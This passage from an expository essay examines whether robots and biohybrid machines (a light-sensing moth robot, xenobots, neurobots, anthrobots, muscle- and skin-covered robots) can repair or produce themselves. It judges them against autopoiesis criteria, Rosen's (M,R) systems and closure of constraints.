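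The robot was therefore able to respond to something that it could not detect when it was built. It needed a good deal of help to get there:

| What the new sensor needed | Who or what supplied it |
|---|---|
| Chemicals | The researchers, who purified the pyrrole and mixed the liquid |
| A decision to fill the veins | A user's command |
| Light to harden the polymer | A lamp outside the robot |
| The pattern | A mask that the researchers placed over the body |
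| Gold wires to read the sensor | The researchers, who embedded them by hand during printing |
| Power to flap the wings | A laboratory power supply |

The robot needed the power supply because each flap uses 6.6 watts for five seconds, or 33 joules. Its own battery, which runs the processor, stores about 150 joules, enough for about four flaps. The researchers also replaced the reactive mixture with isopropanol, an ordinary solvent, to show that one pump could fill the whole body.

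Pankratov and colleagues call the work a proof of concept with a single chemical reaction and a predetermined outcome. They expect that outdoors, a robot's posture, its own shadow and the direction of the light would determine where a sensor forms, as the mask did in the laboratory. That would let the surroundings shape the body in a way that no modular robot allows. But if sunlight hardened and darkened a patch of plastic where nobody had embedded gold wires, the robot could not read it.

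The patch also keeps changing after it forms. Leftover pyrrole continues to join the polymer, so the sensor became more sensitive with repeated exposure. The researchers see this change as a material record of the robot's experience. In a measuring instrument it would be a fault, because the same light would give different readings at different times. The sensor still worked after more than four months in storage.

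Growing a sensor differs from self-healing, which returns a body to an earlier state. The same method could perhaps replace a damaged sensor, but the paper reports no test of this. The reaction is irreversible, so the old patch would remain in the plastic. The robot's parts closure is slightly above zero if one counts the patch as a part, but the patch does not help make anything else, and people supplied the pump, veins and wires needed to grow it.

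Other robots already take some raw material from their surroundings, such as the root-like machines Pankratov and colleagues mention, which grow by binding soil at their tips. They suggest that a future moth could harvest its chemicals from the environment instead of carrying a supply, but they leave the details to later work. For this study, they distilled the pyrrole under reduced pressure and stored it under argon at −18 °C. A robot that had to do the same would need a still, a freezer and a supply of argon, as well as a way to make parts for that equipment.

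## Building robots from living cells that heal

Unlike the robot moth, living cells make their own parts from food, and many tissues close a wound without help. Several groups have therefore built machines from cells alone or from cells on a frame of plastic or gel. But a laboratory usually has to provide the cells and keep them alive, so a machine that heals may still depend heavily on people.

### Xenobots carved to a computer's design

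Xenobots take their name from *Xenopus laevis*, the African clawed frog. *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms* (Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues, 2020) described the first ones, whose shapes came from an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm assembled virtual bodies from two kinds of building block, one passive like skin and one that contracts like heart muscle. It started with random bodies, simulated each for ten seconds, and replaced those that travelled least with altered copies of those that travelled furthest. The team ran the search 100 times from different starting bodies.

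The team then discarded designs that would probably fail in real tissue. A design had to keep moving when its muscle blocks contracted at random times, because the researchers could not set the rhythm of real heart cells. It also could not have narrow notches, because clumps of embryonic frog cells tend to close small gaps. This is useful after a cut, but it would also fill in an intended notch.

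To build a body, the researchers separated cells from very early embryos and let them stick together again in a clump. They carved the clump by hand with fine forceps and a hot wire 13 micrometres thick, and embedded cells that would grow into heart muscle. Frog skin normally grows cilia, tiny beating hairs that could also have moved the body. The team injected embryos with RNA to suppress the cilia, so that all movement came from muscle pushing against the dish.

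Six copies of one design made 27 runs of ten minutes each and moved in the direction the simulation had predicted. They moved much less when the researchers turned them upside down, as the simulation had also predicted. This is good evidence that the designed shape mattered, but only for one design. The simulation had needed correcting because the bodies in an early version spent 47 per cent of each stride in the air, whereas the real ones never left the bottom of the dish.

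Kriegman and colleagues add that the carved bodies kept their shape and closed cuts by themselves, although nobody had selected the designs for healing. The ability came with the cells, whereas a silicone robot would heal only if a chemist had made its material to do so.

### Xenobots that form themselves

The xenobots in *A cellular platform for the development of synthetic living machines* (Blackiston, Lederer and colleagues, 2021) swim with cilia, which the earlier team had suppressed. They needed neither a computer's design nor heart muscle. Science News' *Frog skin cells turned themselves into living machines* calls them self-made "in a way".

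*Engineered Living Systems With Self‐Organizing Neural Networks* (Fotowat, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a body forms. A researcher cuts a patch of tissue called the animal cap from the top of an early embryo. In the embryo, this patch would have become skin and nerve tissue. In a dish of salt solution, it curls into a bowl and closes into a ball within about 30 minutes. By the third day, it has grown cilia and begun to swim. The finished ball is about 0.8 millimetres across and contains the four cell types found in a tadpole's skin.

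These xenobots closed a cut halfway through their bodies and became round again within 15 minutes, much faster than most self-healing rubbers. None died of the injury, according to *AI-Driven Control Strategies for Biomimetic Robotics*. But the tissue also forms a ball when first cut from the embryo. The experiment shows that the tissue can close up a second time, but is weaker evidence that it could restore a more complicated body. The carved xenobots would be a better test of that, but Kriegman and colleagues mention their healing only briefly.

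Researchers supply less here than for the carved bodies. They provide the embryo, the cut, the salt solution and a suitable temperature. Fotowat and colleagues kept their xenobots in an incubator at 14 °C, ran experiments at about 18 °C, and did not feed them. Early frog cells contain yolk from the mother, which lasts a xenobot about nine or ten days. Healing must also draw on this yolk, so a xenobot can repair itself without outside energy or material, but only until the yolk runs out.

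### Gathering loose cells into new xenobots

Some xenobots can also assemble others. Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021), in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, put xenobots in dishes with loose frog cells, at densities of 25 to 150 cells per square millimetre. As the xenobots swam, they pushed the loose cells into piles. The cells in a pile stuck together and could develop into a new swimming ball, which then built piles of its own. Nobody had altered the cells' genes.

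In four of five trials, the xenobots' replication stopped after one new generation, and in the fifth it stopped after two. The researchers then used a supercomputer to search for a better shape for the first parents. According to the University of Vermont's *Team Builds First Living Robots That Can Reproduce*, months of computing produced some strange designs, including a ball with a wedge-shaped mouth, like the video-game character Pac-Man. Blackiston built parents in that shape, and their line continued for four new generations.

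A mouth presumably helps a parent collect more cells, but its children do not inherit it, because the loose cells form a ball regardless of which shape pushed them together. The computer therefore improved the first round of gathering directly and the later rounds only indirectly.

Xenobots do not make the cells that go into their offspring. People get these cells by taking embryos apart, and must supply more for each new generation. Zykov and Lipson's robot similarly copied itself from ready-made cubes. But the robot had to put each cube in the right place, whereas a rough pile of cells can organize itself, grow cilia and start to swim.

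### Xenobots with nerve cells

Ordinary xenobots have no nervous system. Fotowat and colleagues implanted cells that would develop into nerve cells, and called the result a neurobot. Building it alternated closely between laboratory work and the cells' own development.

| Stage | What the researchers do | What the cells do |
|---|---|---|
| Separating cells | Put 40 to 50 animal caps in a solution without calcium or magnesium | Come apart within 40 minutes |
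| Making nerve precursors | Keep the cells apart for three to four hours | Start to become nerve cells |
| Forming clumps | Gather the cells by shaking the dish | Stick together within about an hour |
| Implanting | Place clumps inside a fresh animal cap | Close around the clumps, usually within 15 minutes |
| Growth | Keep the body at 14 °C | Grow nerve fibres and cilia, and swim by the third day |

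The implanted cells became nerve cells. They were electrically active and grew fibres towards the surface, in a different pattern in every neurobot. It is much less certain that they control how a neurobot swims.

The team filmed the bots for 30 minutes and counted the separate rhythms in each one's path. A steady circle has one, and a path that loops like a spirograph drawing has several. Neurobots had more complex paths than ordinary xenobots (*p* = 0.039), although they travelled no further and were no faster on average. One of 47 neurobots failed to move, compared with six of 48 ordinary xenobots. If nerve cells made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 11 per cent of the time.

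Other results suggest that the nerve cells may affect movement indirectly. Neurobots had fewer ciliated cells for their size, which could change how they swim even if no nerve signal reached the cilia. Neurobots with more nerve fibres did not have reliably more complex paths. Bots with implants that had not become nerve cells also had somewhat more complex paths than ordinary bots, though that difference could be due to chance.

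A drug test gave stronger but inconclusive evidence that nerve cells contribute to complex movement. The drug, pentylenetetrazole, blocks a receptor through which nerve cells inhibit one another, and it can cause seizures in animals. It simplified the paths of 14 of 16 ordinary xenobots but made the movement of most of the 16 neurobots more complex. Since ordinary xenobots have no nerve cells, the drug must also act on other cells. Fotowat and colleagues acknowledge that the contribution of nerve cells to complex movement "remains elusive".

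The neurobots had also switched on many genes that frogs use for vision. This surprised Leonid Moroz, a neuroscientist outside the project, who called the work "a good Pandora's box" in The Scientist's *Neurobots*. These genes can be active without an eye forming, and the team has yet to test whether neurobots respond to light. Nerves influence regeneration in many animals, but the team did not test whether nerve cells help a wounded neurobot heal.

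### Anthrobots from human airway cells

Embryonic tissue is unusually good at reorganizing itself, so xenobots could have been a peculiarity of frog embryos. *Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells* (2023) introduced anthrobots, which grow from adult human airway cells without gene editing. Gizem Gumuskaya, who helped develop them, told Freethink that they do not need "tweezers or scalpels to give them shape" (*Tiny biobots surprise their creators by healing wound*).

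Anthrobots need a particular sequence of surroundings to form. Gumuskaya, Davey and colleagues (2025), in *The Morphological, Behavioral, and Transcriptomic Life Cycle of Anthrobots*, grew the cells for 14 days in a gel that imitates the material around cells in the body. The cells divided and formed hollow balls with their cilia on the inside, where they could not move the ball. The researchers then dissolved the gel. Over the next 48 hours, the balls turned inside out, and the cilia, now on the outside, let them swim. The cells turn the balls inside out themselves, but a person decides when to make the change from gel to liquid that starts the process.

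Of the 28 growths the researchers followed, 16 never grew beyond a single cell. Of the other 12, nine formed when growing balls merged, and three came from a single cell. Only a quarter of those that grew in this sample came from one cell, though news accounts often describe anthrobots that way.

Anthrobots live for about 45 to 60 days in the laboratory and then break down, according to the Wyss Institute's *scientists build tiny biological robots from human cells*. Gumuskaya and colleagues report that anthrobots can heal themselves. They also found that the cells' epigenetic age, an estimate based on chemical marks on the DNA, fell markedly when the cells became anthrobots. A lower epigenetic age does not by itself mean that an anthrobot will live longer or heal better.

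Anthrobots became better known for helping other cells heal in an experiment. Researchers scratched a layer of nerve cells in a dish and laid clusters of anthrobots across the gap. Fierce Biotech's *'Fascinating and completely unexpected'* reports that within 72 hours nerve tissue was growing across the gap beneath the clusters. A piece of gel left on another scratch for four days had no effect, so contact with an object was probably not enough. A clump of ordinary airway cells might have worked as well as the anthrobots, so the comparison does not show that anthrobots are special. The experiment is also little evidence of whether an anthrobot can repair itself, since the anthrobots were repairing something else.

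### Muscle and skin on an artificial frame

Many biohybrid robots have a body of plastic or gel and use living tissue for only one job. *Frog muscle put to use in swimming robotic manta ray* (Uko, 2026) describes a small swimmer driven by muscle from a bullfrog's leg and controlled by light. *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells* (Nield, 2026) covers a robot dog with living human nerve cells in its control system, but those cells could not repair a broken metal leg.

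Muscle offers more scope for repair. In 2017, Ritu Raman and colleagues damaged muscle they had grown to power small robots and restored its full function within two days. They used a treatment modelled on how muscle heals in the body, so the recovery depended on people as well as on the tissue. *AI-Driven Control Strategies for Biomimetic Robotics* also includes a muscle actuator that becomes stronger as it contracts among its examples of self-healing. But exercise can strengthen uninjured muscle too, so getting stronger is not by itself evidence of repair.

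Shoji Takeuchi's group at the University of Tokyo covered a motorized finger with living human skin in 2022. They placed the finger in a mixture of collagen and cells from the lower layer of skin. The mixture shrank tightly around the finger, and the researchers then added the cells that form the outer layer. After wounding the skin, they laid a sheet of collagen over the cut. The cells gradually incorporated the sheet, and the repaired skin could stretch again as the finger bent. The repair still relied on a person to notice the wound and apply the sheet.

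None of these machines can repair its frame, even if its tissue heals. A cracked plastic fin stays cracked however healthy its muscle is, and each contraction may widen the crack. Skin on a robot finger could heal over a worn joint without repairing it, and might hide the damage from whoever maintains the robot.

An entirely cellular robot avoids this mismatch because all of its parts can help it heal, but it lacks the strength of a frame. Xenobots and anthrobots are tiny and live in liquid, where they do not have to support much weight.

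### Starvation, infection, drying and tearing

Living tissue uses energy even when the robot is idle, so muscle stored without nutrients would die within days. Most biohybrid robots therefore stay in a culture medium, a liquid that supplies sugar and other nutrients. People have to replace the liquid as the cells use up the nutrients and release waste.

Size makes feeding harder. Without blood vessels, food reaches the inner cells mainly by diffusion, and the time this takes grows with the square of the distance. Suppose sugar takes ten seconds to diffuse 0.1 millimetres into a tissue. One centimetre is 100 times as far, so it takes 100² times as long:

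10 × 10,000 = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

Cells at the surface of a thick muscle would use up most of the sugar long before it reached the center, so cells in the middle can starve even when the surrounding medium contains plenty. Builders can keep the tissue thin or add channels for the medium, but the channels can block or leak.

The medium also feeds bacteria and fungi. An animal's immune system attacks them, but a strip of muscle or skin on a robot has no immune system. Laboratories rely on sterile equipment and often on antibiotics. A robot that worked in a pond or a collapsed building would have neither, and each cut would let microbes further into the tissue.

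Most of these machines also risk drying out in air. Human skin resists drying partly because blood keeps supplying it with water. Takeuchi's robot skin had no blood supply, so it had to be kept moist, and it was much weaker than natural skin. Drying can prevent healing because the cells have to survive long enough to close the wound, and a wound dries faster than intact skin.

Muscle can also damage itself. Muscle cells in culture pull on the material around them even without stimulation, and over several days a strip can shrink, thin out or tear away from its anchors. In 2018, Takeuchi and two colleagues mounted two muscles on opposite sides of a joint, so that each kept the other stretched. This prevented the shrinkage and let the robot work for about a week, but if one muscle tears, the other has nothing to pull against.

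Whether cut tissue heals by itself depends partly on how the builder attached it, because contraction can close a wound or widen it. In a cut xenobot, the edges of the wound contract and pull the surface shut. When a muscle strip stretched between two anchors is cut right across, the two halves pull away from each other.

Kriegman and colleagues see xenobots' short lives as an advantage, because a machine that soon dies is safer to release. But a xenobot that could find food and keep healing for years would be more useful, although it would also be harder to get rid of.

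### Robots, organisms or both

Some developmental biologists have argued on social media that a xenobot is just an animal cap, a piece of tissue biologists have long studied, and is neither a robot nor engineered. In *Biological Robots* (2023), Douglas Blackiston accepts that this position "has merit" but considers it too narrow.

The critics have a stronger case against some xenobots than others. The 2021 xenobots come from an animal cap that rounds up and grows cilia without a designer choosing either feature. The carved xenobots of 2020 have a shape that no frog embryo takes and that a program selected for a task. Josh Bongard, who also built the four-legged robot that modelled its own body, says in Scientific American's *These Researchers Used AI to Design a Completely New ‘Animal Robot’* that xenobots have "been created by AI" and are "definitely not a normal animal". "Created by AI"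 fits the carved xenobots and the Pac-Man-shaped parents, but not the balls that form by themselves.

He also points out that xenobots have no hidden remote control. This distinguishes them from Wyder's Truss Links, which an operator moved with a keyboard, but not from animals such as tadpoles, which also move without an operator.

Gumuskaya and colleagues distinguish anthrobots from organoids by their purpose. Biologists were already growing balls of airway cells, called organoids, to study how the airway works. An organoid is meant to reproduce natural tissue, whereas an anthrobot is meant to do something new and useful. This is a reasonable way to define a research field, but it means that two identical balls of cells could be classified differently if laboratories made them for different purposes.

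Evidence suggests that the cells themselves change in their new circumstances. *Life Cycle of Anthrobots* reports significant changes in the activity of 8,992 of 22,518 gene transcripts when airway cells became anthrobots. *Basal Xenobot transcriptomics reveals changes and novel control modality* (2025) also found changes in gene activity in frog cells that had taken on their new form without added genes or chemical signals. This counts against the view that a xenobot is just embryonic skin in a dish. But it does not make the cells a robot, because gene activity also changes after an ordinary injury.

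There are different reasons to doubt that xenobots are organisms. They cannot eat, and their replication stops after a few generations. Neither fact shows that they aren't organisms, because a frog embryo also lives on yolk before it can feed, and a mule is an organism although it is usually sterile.

Bongard has called xenobots "a new class of artifact: a living, programmable organism". A xenobot can be both an artifact and an organism, because "artifact" describes where a thing came from and "organism" describes how it works. "Programmable" is harder to justify. Researchers can choose a xenobot's starting shape, and Blackiston's team added a protein that records whether the body has been exposed to light of a certain wavelength. But the protein records only that one event, and nobody has yet shown that they can give a finished xenobot a new task as they would a computer.

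## Judging whether a repair counts as self-production

Calling a xenobot an organism or an artifact does not settle whether it produces itself. *Autopoiesis* (Varela, Maturana and Uribe, 1974) contains a computer model of a minimal autopoietic, or self-producing, system and six questions for deciding whether a system is autopoietic. Whitaker (2001) quotes the questions with page references in *Autopoiesis Checklist*. He remarks that the core literature has no other list as concise, although its brevity does not make it clear.

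### The six questions

An observer takes the questions in order and stops at the first "no". In plainer words than the original, they are:

1. Does the system have a boundary that an observer can identify by interacting with it?
2. Does it have components?
3. Is it mechanistic, meaning that the components' properties determine how they interact and change?
4. Do the components of the boundary form it through their own interactions with one another?
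5. Do the system's components produce those boundary components, either from existing components or from elements that enter from outside?
6. Do they produce all the other components in the same way?

A car factory meets the first three criteria but not the fourth, because builders put up its walls. A set of chemicals in a flask that speed up one another's production comes closer to self-production, but the chemicals don't make the flask. *Autopoietic and (M,R) systems* (Letelier, Marín and Mpodozis, 2003) uses this need for an outside container to distinguish such sets from autopoietic systems.

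The fifth question explicitly allows a system to transform or couple elements that enter through its boundary, so importing raw materials such as sugar does not disqualify a bacterium. But the coupling has to produce the component. A robot that clips on a ready-made leg does not meet this requirement, even though it has coupled an outside element to itself.

The sixth question contradicts itself in a way that matters for machines. A system can pass even if it contains components that nothing inside it produces, provided they are permanent and necessary for producing others. But the paper also says that a system fails if it contains any component it does not produce. A system with a permanent, necessary component that it does not produce therefore both passes and fails. The exemption may exist to accommodate the paper's own computer model, in which a catalyst turns simple particles into links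 for a membrane but nothing produces the catalyst. Whitaker's notes on the question follow the strict version. Freitas and Merkle's book on replicating machines reprints the criteria with the exemption but omits the condition for failing.

A robot that contained a durable, shop-bought 3D printer and used it to make all its other parts might pass the lenient version but would fail the strict one. None of the machines described so far is close enough to passing for the difference to matter.

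### Six machines

The tables apply the strict version to one machine of each main kind. A strict observer would stop at each machine's first "no", but the later answers are useful for comparison.

| Machine | 1. Identifiable boundary | 2. Components | 3. Mechanistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bongard's walker | Yes, the surface of its body | Yes, limbs, motors and sensors | Yes, its movement depends on how the limbs connect |
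| Terryn's healing gripper | Yes, its rubber wall | Yes, polymer chains and crosslinks | Yes, the chains' reactive groups determine how they bond |
| Slavkov's swarm | Doubtful, as robots can detect the edge but don't attach to one another | Yes, the robots | Yes, their messages and movements determine the shape |
| Truss Link tetrahedron | Yes, the outline of an open frame | Yes, the links | Yes, its movement depends on how the links join and stretch |
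| Moth robot | Yes, its plastic surface | Yes, plastic, liquid, wires and processor | Yes, light turns the liquid into a polymer |
| Xenobot | Yes, its outer layer of cells | Yes, cells, or the molecules in them | Yes, the cells stick together and pull on one another |

| Machine | 4. Boundary forms itself | 5. Boundary components produced inside | 6. Everything else produced inside |
|---|---|---|---|
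| Bongard's walker | No, people assembled the body | No, the limbs came from a workshop | No, nor did it make its motors or sensors |
| Terryn's healing gripper | Partly, the chains rejoin but people shaped the wall | Partly, new crosslinks form between chains that chemists made | No, it makes no new chains |
| Slavkov's swarm | Yes, the robots' own movements place the edge | No, robots move to the edge ready-made | No, it makes no robots |
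| Truss Link tetrahedron | Partly, magnets hold it together but an operator steered the links | No, the links arrive finished | No, it makes no motors or batteries |
| Moth robot | No, a 3D printer formed the body | Slightly, a polymer patch forms in the surface | No, people made the pump, wires and processor |
| Xenobot | Yes, the tissue closes into a ball | Yes, embryonic cells develop into ciliated skin | Yes for each cell's molecules, but unclear for the whole body |

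The first three questions exclude very little, since a car engine would pass them all. Some of the simplest machines do better on the fourth. The swarm passes because its edge is wherever the robots stop. Bongard's walker has a far more elaborate program but fails because people assembled its surface.

The "partly" rating for the healing gripper in the fifth column is fair. Each crosslink that forms across a cut is new, and an engineer could reasonably call it a component that the material has produced. Matsuda's growing gel would rate higher because it builds new polymer from small molecules. But the gripper's crosslinks don't make more furan or maleimide, the groups from which crosslinks form, whereas a cell's enzymes make more enzymes.

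For the xenobot, the answer to the sixth question depends on what counts as a component. If the components are molecules, the answer is yes, as for any living cell. If they are cells, the evidence is weaker. The test is whether the xenobot's cells sustain one another. Their origin in an embryo can't count against it, since every organism starts with material from a parent.

The cells of an adult frog clearly depend on each other to stay alive. Gut cells absorb food, heart muscle pumps blood, and a skin cell cut off from both soon dies. A xenobot's cells each carry their own yolk and share no blood supply. In the replication experiments, loose frog cells also lived long enough in a dish for xenobots to gather them into piles. This suggests that a xenobot is closer to a group of self-producing cells with a shared surface than to a single self-producing body. Comparing how long loose and assembled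 cells live, given the same yolk, would help settle the question.

### A robot that orders its own parts

None of these machines was designed to pass the test, but the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagined one that was. His blog post *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* responds to an article by the neuroscientist Anil Seth, then forthcoming in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. Seth doubts that AI systems are conscious, partly because they do not regenerate their own material. Schwitzgebel sets consciousness aside and argues that engineers could build a minimally autopoietic robot with familiar tools.

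His robot runs on solar power and walks towards light when its charge is low. Electromagnets hold its modules together, so it falls apart if the power fails. When it detects a fault, say in the upper part of its left leg, it orders a replacement. It scans the delivered part and rejects it if it is incompatible or fake. Otherwise, it releases the damaged part and installs the new one. It has three processors, so two can keep it running while the third is replaced. Sensors inside the plastic shell detect light coming through cracks.

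The electromagnets are a clever answer to the objection that a robot can sit on a shelf for a year and still be the same robot, because this one has to keep working to stay in one piece. If it stopped, however, its modules would lie undamaged on the floor and someone could reassemble them a year later, whereas the components of a dead cell break down.

Schwitzgebel anticipates four objections:

- **The parts are shipped in.** Humans also depend on vitamins and amino acids that they cannot make, and sometimes order them online.
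- **The robot manufactures nothing.** A leg could arrive as three modules, which the robot joins to make the leg.
- **A human maintains itself at several levels, from cells to the whole body.** It is not clear why genuine autopoiesis needs more than one level, and one could imagine similar upkeep within the robot's subsystems or across a group of robots.
- **The replacement is only occasional.** It is not clear why it must be continuous. If it must, the robot could live in acid that eats its shell, and small tubes could keep supplying fresh lacquer from a refillable bag.

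To see how far these answers go, it helps to trace what happens when a leg module fails.

| Step | Where it starts |
|---|---|
| Sunlight becomes electric charge | Outside, as for a plant |
| A fault leads to an order | Inside, in the sensors and processors |
| Raw materials become a new module | Outside, in a supplier's factory |
| The module reaches the robot | Outside, with a courier |
| The robot accepts or rejects the module | Inside, in the scanner |
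| The module becomes part of the leg | Inside, with whatever does the installing |

The robot makes all the decisions, which the Truss Links cannot do, but only the factory makes its modules.

The installer also needs spare parts. Schwitzgebel does not describe how the robot would replace it, but two arms could each service the other. Installation would then form a closed loop, in which every part of the robot, including the arms, could have been installed by another part, even though all the parts were made elsewhere. With some human help at the start, the robot might outlast its builders, but only while the factory kept supplying parts.

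People also depend on parts made elsewhere. An adult human cannot make nine of the 20 amino acids in proteins. But building a protein from amino acids is very different from clipping three modules together. A protein of 300 amino acids is one of 20³⁰⁰, or about 10³⁹⁰, possible sequences, and the body's own machinery assembles the right one. If the robot's three modules fit together in only one way, the supplier has determined everything about the leg except when it is built.

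Vitamins are a better example for Schwitzgebel's argument. Several become working parts of enzymes after only small changes, so humans do import pieces of the machinery that makes their bodies. Every person would fail a test that required total independence from outside products. But the body still builds the protein that holds the vitamin and gives it a function.

The lacquer is the most promising part of the example. If it hardens through a chemical reaction, the robot produces some of its own boundary, much as the moth robot produced its patch. The robot would then need to make the tubes that carry the lacquer.

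### What Rosen meant by repair

It is hard to tell from a delivered part alone whether it is more like food or more like an organ. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen began working on a better criterion in 1958, well before anyone used the word "autopoiesis". His metabolism-repair systems, or (M,R) systems, have components that turn some materials into others and "repair" subsystems that make new copies of those components.

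Letelier and colleagues illustrate Rosen's idea of repair with the first steps of sugar breakdown in a cell. The enzyme hexokinase attaches a phosphate group to glucose, and a second enzyme rearranges the product. The reactions leave both enzymes unchanged, but enzymes eventually break down, so the cell has to keep making more. Rosen therefore uses "repair" to mean replacing a component with a newly made one, whereas engineers usually use it to mean fixing the old one.

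This leads to an infinite regress, because whatever makes hexokinase also wears out and needs a maker. Rosen's solution was to let the system as a whole produce its repair subsystems.

He expressed it with functions. Let *A* be the set of possible starting materials and *B* the set of possible products. Metabolism is a function *f* that turns a particular *a* into a particular *b*:

*b* = *f*(*a*).

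Repair is a function Φ (phi) that uses the products to specify the metabolism:

Φ(*b*) = *f*.

Something must also specify Φ, so Rosen introduced a third function, β (beta), with

β(*f*) = Φ.

A fourth function to produce β would restart the regress. Rosen avoided this by showing that, in some cases, *b* can take the place of β. Suppose there are only two possible repair functions, and that from the same *b*, Φ₁ gives *f*₁ and Φ₂ gives *f*₂. If *f*₁ and *f*₂ differ, *b* and *f*₁ are enough to identify Φ₁. If both repair functions gave *f*₁, there would be no way to tell which one to restore. The loop therefore closes only if different repair functions always give different metabolisms, a condition that Letelier and colleagues say is rarely met. Such a loop is mathematically possible, but showing that a cell has one requires biochemistry.

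Rosen described the result in Aristotle's terms. The material cause of a table is the wood, and the efficient cause is the carpenter. An organism is closed to efficient causes because it contains all of its own. It still needs materials from outside, so Bich and Arnellos (2012), in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, pair closure to efficient causes with openness to material ones. On this view, the amino acids in a meal are material causes. The replacement arm that Schwitzgebel's robot orders is an efficient cause, because it will install other parts, and it comes from outside, so the robot is not closed to efficient causes.

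Bich and Arnellos also argue that self-production is possible only where components transform one another, as molecules do, and where the system is unstable unless it keeps producing. Robot modules change position and charge but remain the same modules. Metal parts could still meet the requirement for transformation if a workshop robot melted down its broken arms and cast new ones, though to count as self-producing the robot would also need to make the furnace.

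Rosen's scheme omits part of the 1974 test, because nothing in it produces a boundary. Letelier and colleagues conclude that autopoietic systems are a special kind of (M,R) system. They suggest that the two may turn out to be the same among systems made of molecules.

### Closure of constraints

Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio developed a more recent version of the idea. They define a constraint as something that affects a process but stays unchanged for as long as the process takes. An enzyme is a constraint because one reaction may take a thousandth of a second, while the enzyme lasts for hours or days. Over those longer periods the enzyme changes, so something has to replace it. A set of constraints is closed when each one depends on at least one other for its existence and helps maintain at least one other.

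Schwitzgebel's robot may fit this definition better. A motor is a constraint, because it turns current into movement and stays much the same while doing so. If each arm replaces the other's worn motors, each arguably keeps the other's constraints in existence. One objection is that a motor works because of how someone wound its coils in a factory. This seems right about finished parts, since the arm only moves the motor to where it will be useful. A robot that rewound its own burned-out coils would have a stronger claim to self-production.

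The account also helps with Schwitzgebel's question about levels. Estrada (2018), in *Conscious Enactive Computation*, reports that Mossio's model requires closure across several scales, which Estrada takes to mean at least two. A thermostat and a house control the temperature in a loop, but nothing in the loop maintains the thermostat. Similarly, at a higher level, Schwitzgebel's robot replaces modules, but nothing inside a module replaces the bearings.

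The levels have to stop somewhere, since no organism makes its own atoms. A natural place to stop is where the parts no longer wear out. Enzymes and bearings wear out all the time, but the atoms in a cell rarely do.

Estrada thinks that enactivists overrate this kind of closure. He suggests looking instead at whether a system's states form a closed path, so that it returns to a state it was in before. His simplest example is water that freezes and thaws. Organisms also return to earlier states, such as a normal temperature, and so do most computer programs. Closed paths are useful for describing stability, and Schwitzgebel's robot would have many of them, but they don't distinguish a body that makes its parts from one that doesn't. Water that freezes and thaws, for example, has produced none of its own molecules.

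### Can a computer reproduce the loop?

Rosen also claimed that no Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can simulate an (M,R) system. If every autopoietic system is an (M,R) system, then no computer can fully simulate a living cell. Letelier and colleagues accept this conclusion and point out that mathematicians know of simple functions that no computer can calculate. Those functions show that such limits exist, but not that they apply to cells.

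Letelier and colleagues also cite a problem with the 1974 computer model. McMullin and Varela (1997) rebuilt it and found that it depended on a rule missing from the published description. The rule, which they recovered from old source code, stops some links from bonding when they are near an existing chain. Letelier and colleagues take this to mean that the model's closure was an artifact of the coding. But McMullin and Varela report that, with the rule included, self-producing organization appeared spontaneously and persisted. The missing rule shows that the original description was incomplete, not that the model was impossible to compute. Someone who agrees with Rosen could still object that the model never makes its catalyst and so was not closed in his sense.

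A more direct reply comes from Mossio and two colleagues, who wrote out a closed system in the lambda calculus. This is a notation in which functions can take other functions, or themselves, as inputs, and a Turing machine can carry out any calculation written in it. For every function *F* in the notation there is an *X* such that

*F*(*X*) = *X*,

so a circular definition is not by itself beyond a computer. Estrada quotes their conclusion that "there are no conceptual or principled problems" in simulating closure. Their result does not prove that Rosen's own formalism is computable, but it puts the burden on his supporters to show what their version of the loop contains that this one lacks.

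The dispute matters less for robots than it may seem, because a robot's body is a physical object, and engineers could build something that they could not fully simulate. Even a successful simulation would not physically produce itself, because a simulated membrane cannot hold real water. Bishop and Nasuto (2026) argue more generally in *From Maps to Metabolism* that a computation is an observer's description of a physical process.

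### All or nothing, or a matter of degree

Rennard (2004), in *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life*, argues that a system is either closed or not, so nothing can be half autopoietic. He counts this against autopoiesis as a definition of life, because biologists increasingly think that life emerged gradually from non-living chemistry. He also objects that Bénard cells, the regular patterns of flow that form in a liquid heated from below, are autopoietic but clearly not alive. This second objection fails because Bénard cells don't meet the 1974 test. The flow arranges the liquid's molecules but doesn't produce any.

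There is a good reason to treat closure as all or nothing. Suppose a system needs ten catalysts and can make nine of them, and that the tenth is necessary for making the others. If the tenth lasts 20 hours on average and decays at a constant rate, the share left after 60 hours is

*e*^(−60/20) = 0.05, or 5 per cent.

The system is 90 per cent closed, and it almost stops within a few days. But it could keep running indefinitely with a steady supply of the tenth catalyst, much as people depend on vitamins from their food. The first cells may well have lived like this, taking in molecules from their surroundings that their descendants later evolved the ability to make. Under a strict standard, cells would not count as self-producing until they could make the last of these molecules themselves.

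On the strict view, none of the five machines without living cells in the second table is self-producing, and neither is the car factory or Schwitzgebel's robot. The xenobot's cells are self-producing, whether or not the xenobot as a whole is. This view is clear, but it treats a robot that grows a sensor as no closer to self-production than one that only limps.

If self-production comes in degrees, the moth robot ranks slightly above the walker, the swarm and the Truss Links. The healing gripper ranks near it, depending on how much a new crosslink counts. The xenobot as a whole can then count as partly self-producing. Adding up the answers in the table would give the wrong order, because the six questions are steps towards a verdict and passing more of them does not mean producing more. The swarm, for example, makes nothing, but it gets a "yes" on the fourth question, where the moth robot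 gets a "no".

A better scale would be parts closure, as used for the invented factory that lacked chips, but counting only the parts that wear out. It could track engineering progress, while the strict test would still mark the point at which the system no longer needs a supplier for anything that does its work. The first machine to reach that point might be unimpressive. A droplet that could not move would pass the test if it contained a handful of catalysts that remade one another and their own membrane. A humanoid that could replace every part of its body with delivered spares would fail because it would still need a supplier.

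## Finding where the target form comes from

A robot that made all its own parts would still need a standard for putting them together. Whether a four-legged robot is missing legs depends on how many it should have, and its physical material doesn't determine that number. Every repair therefore depends on a target form. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can have a target form of its own.

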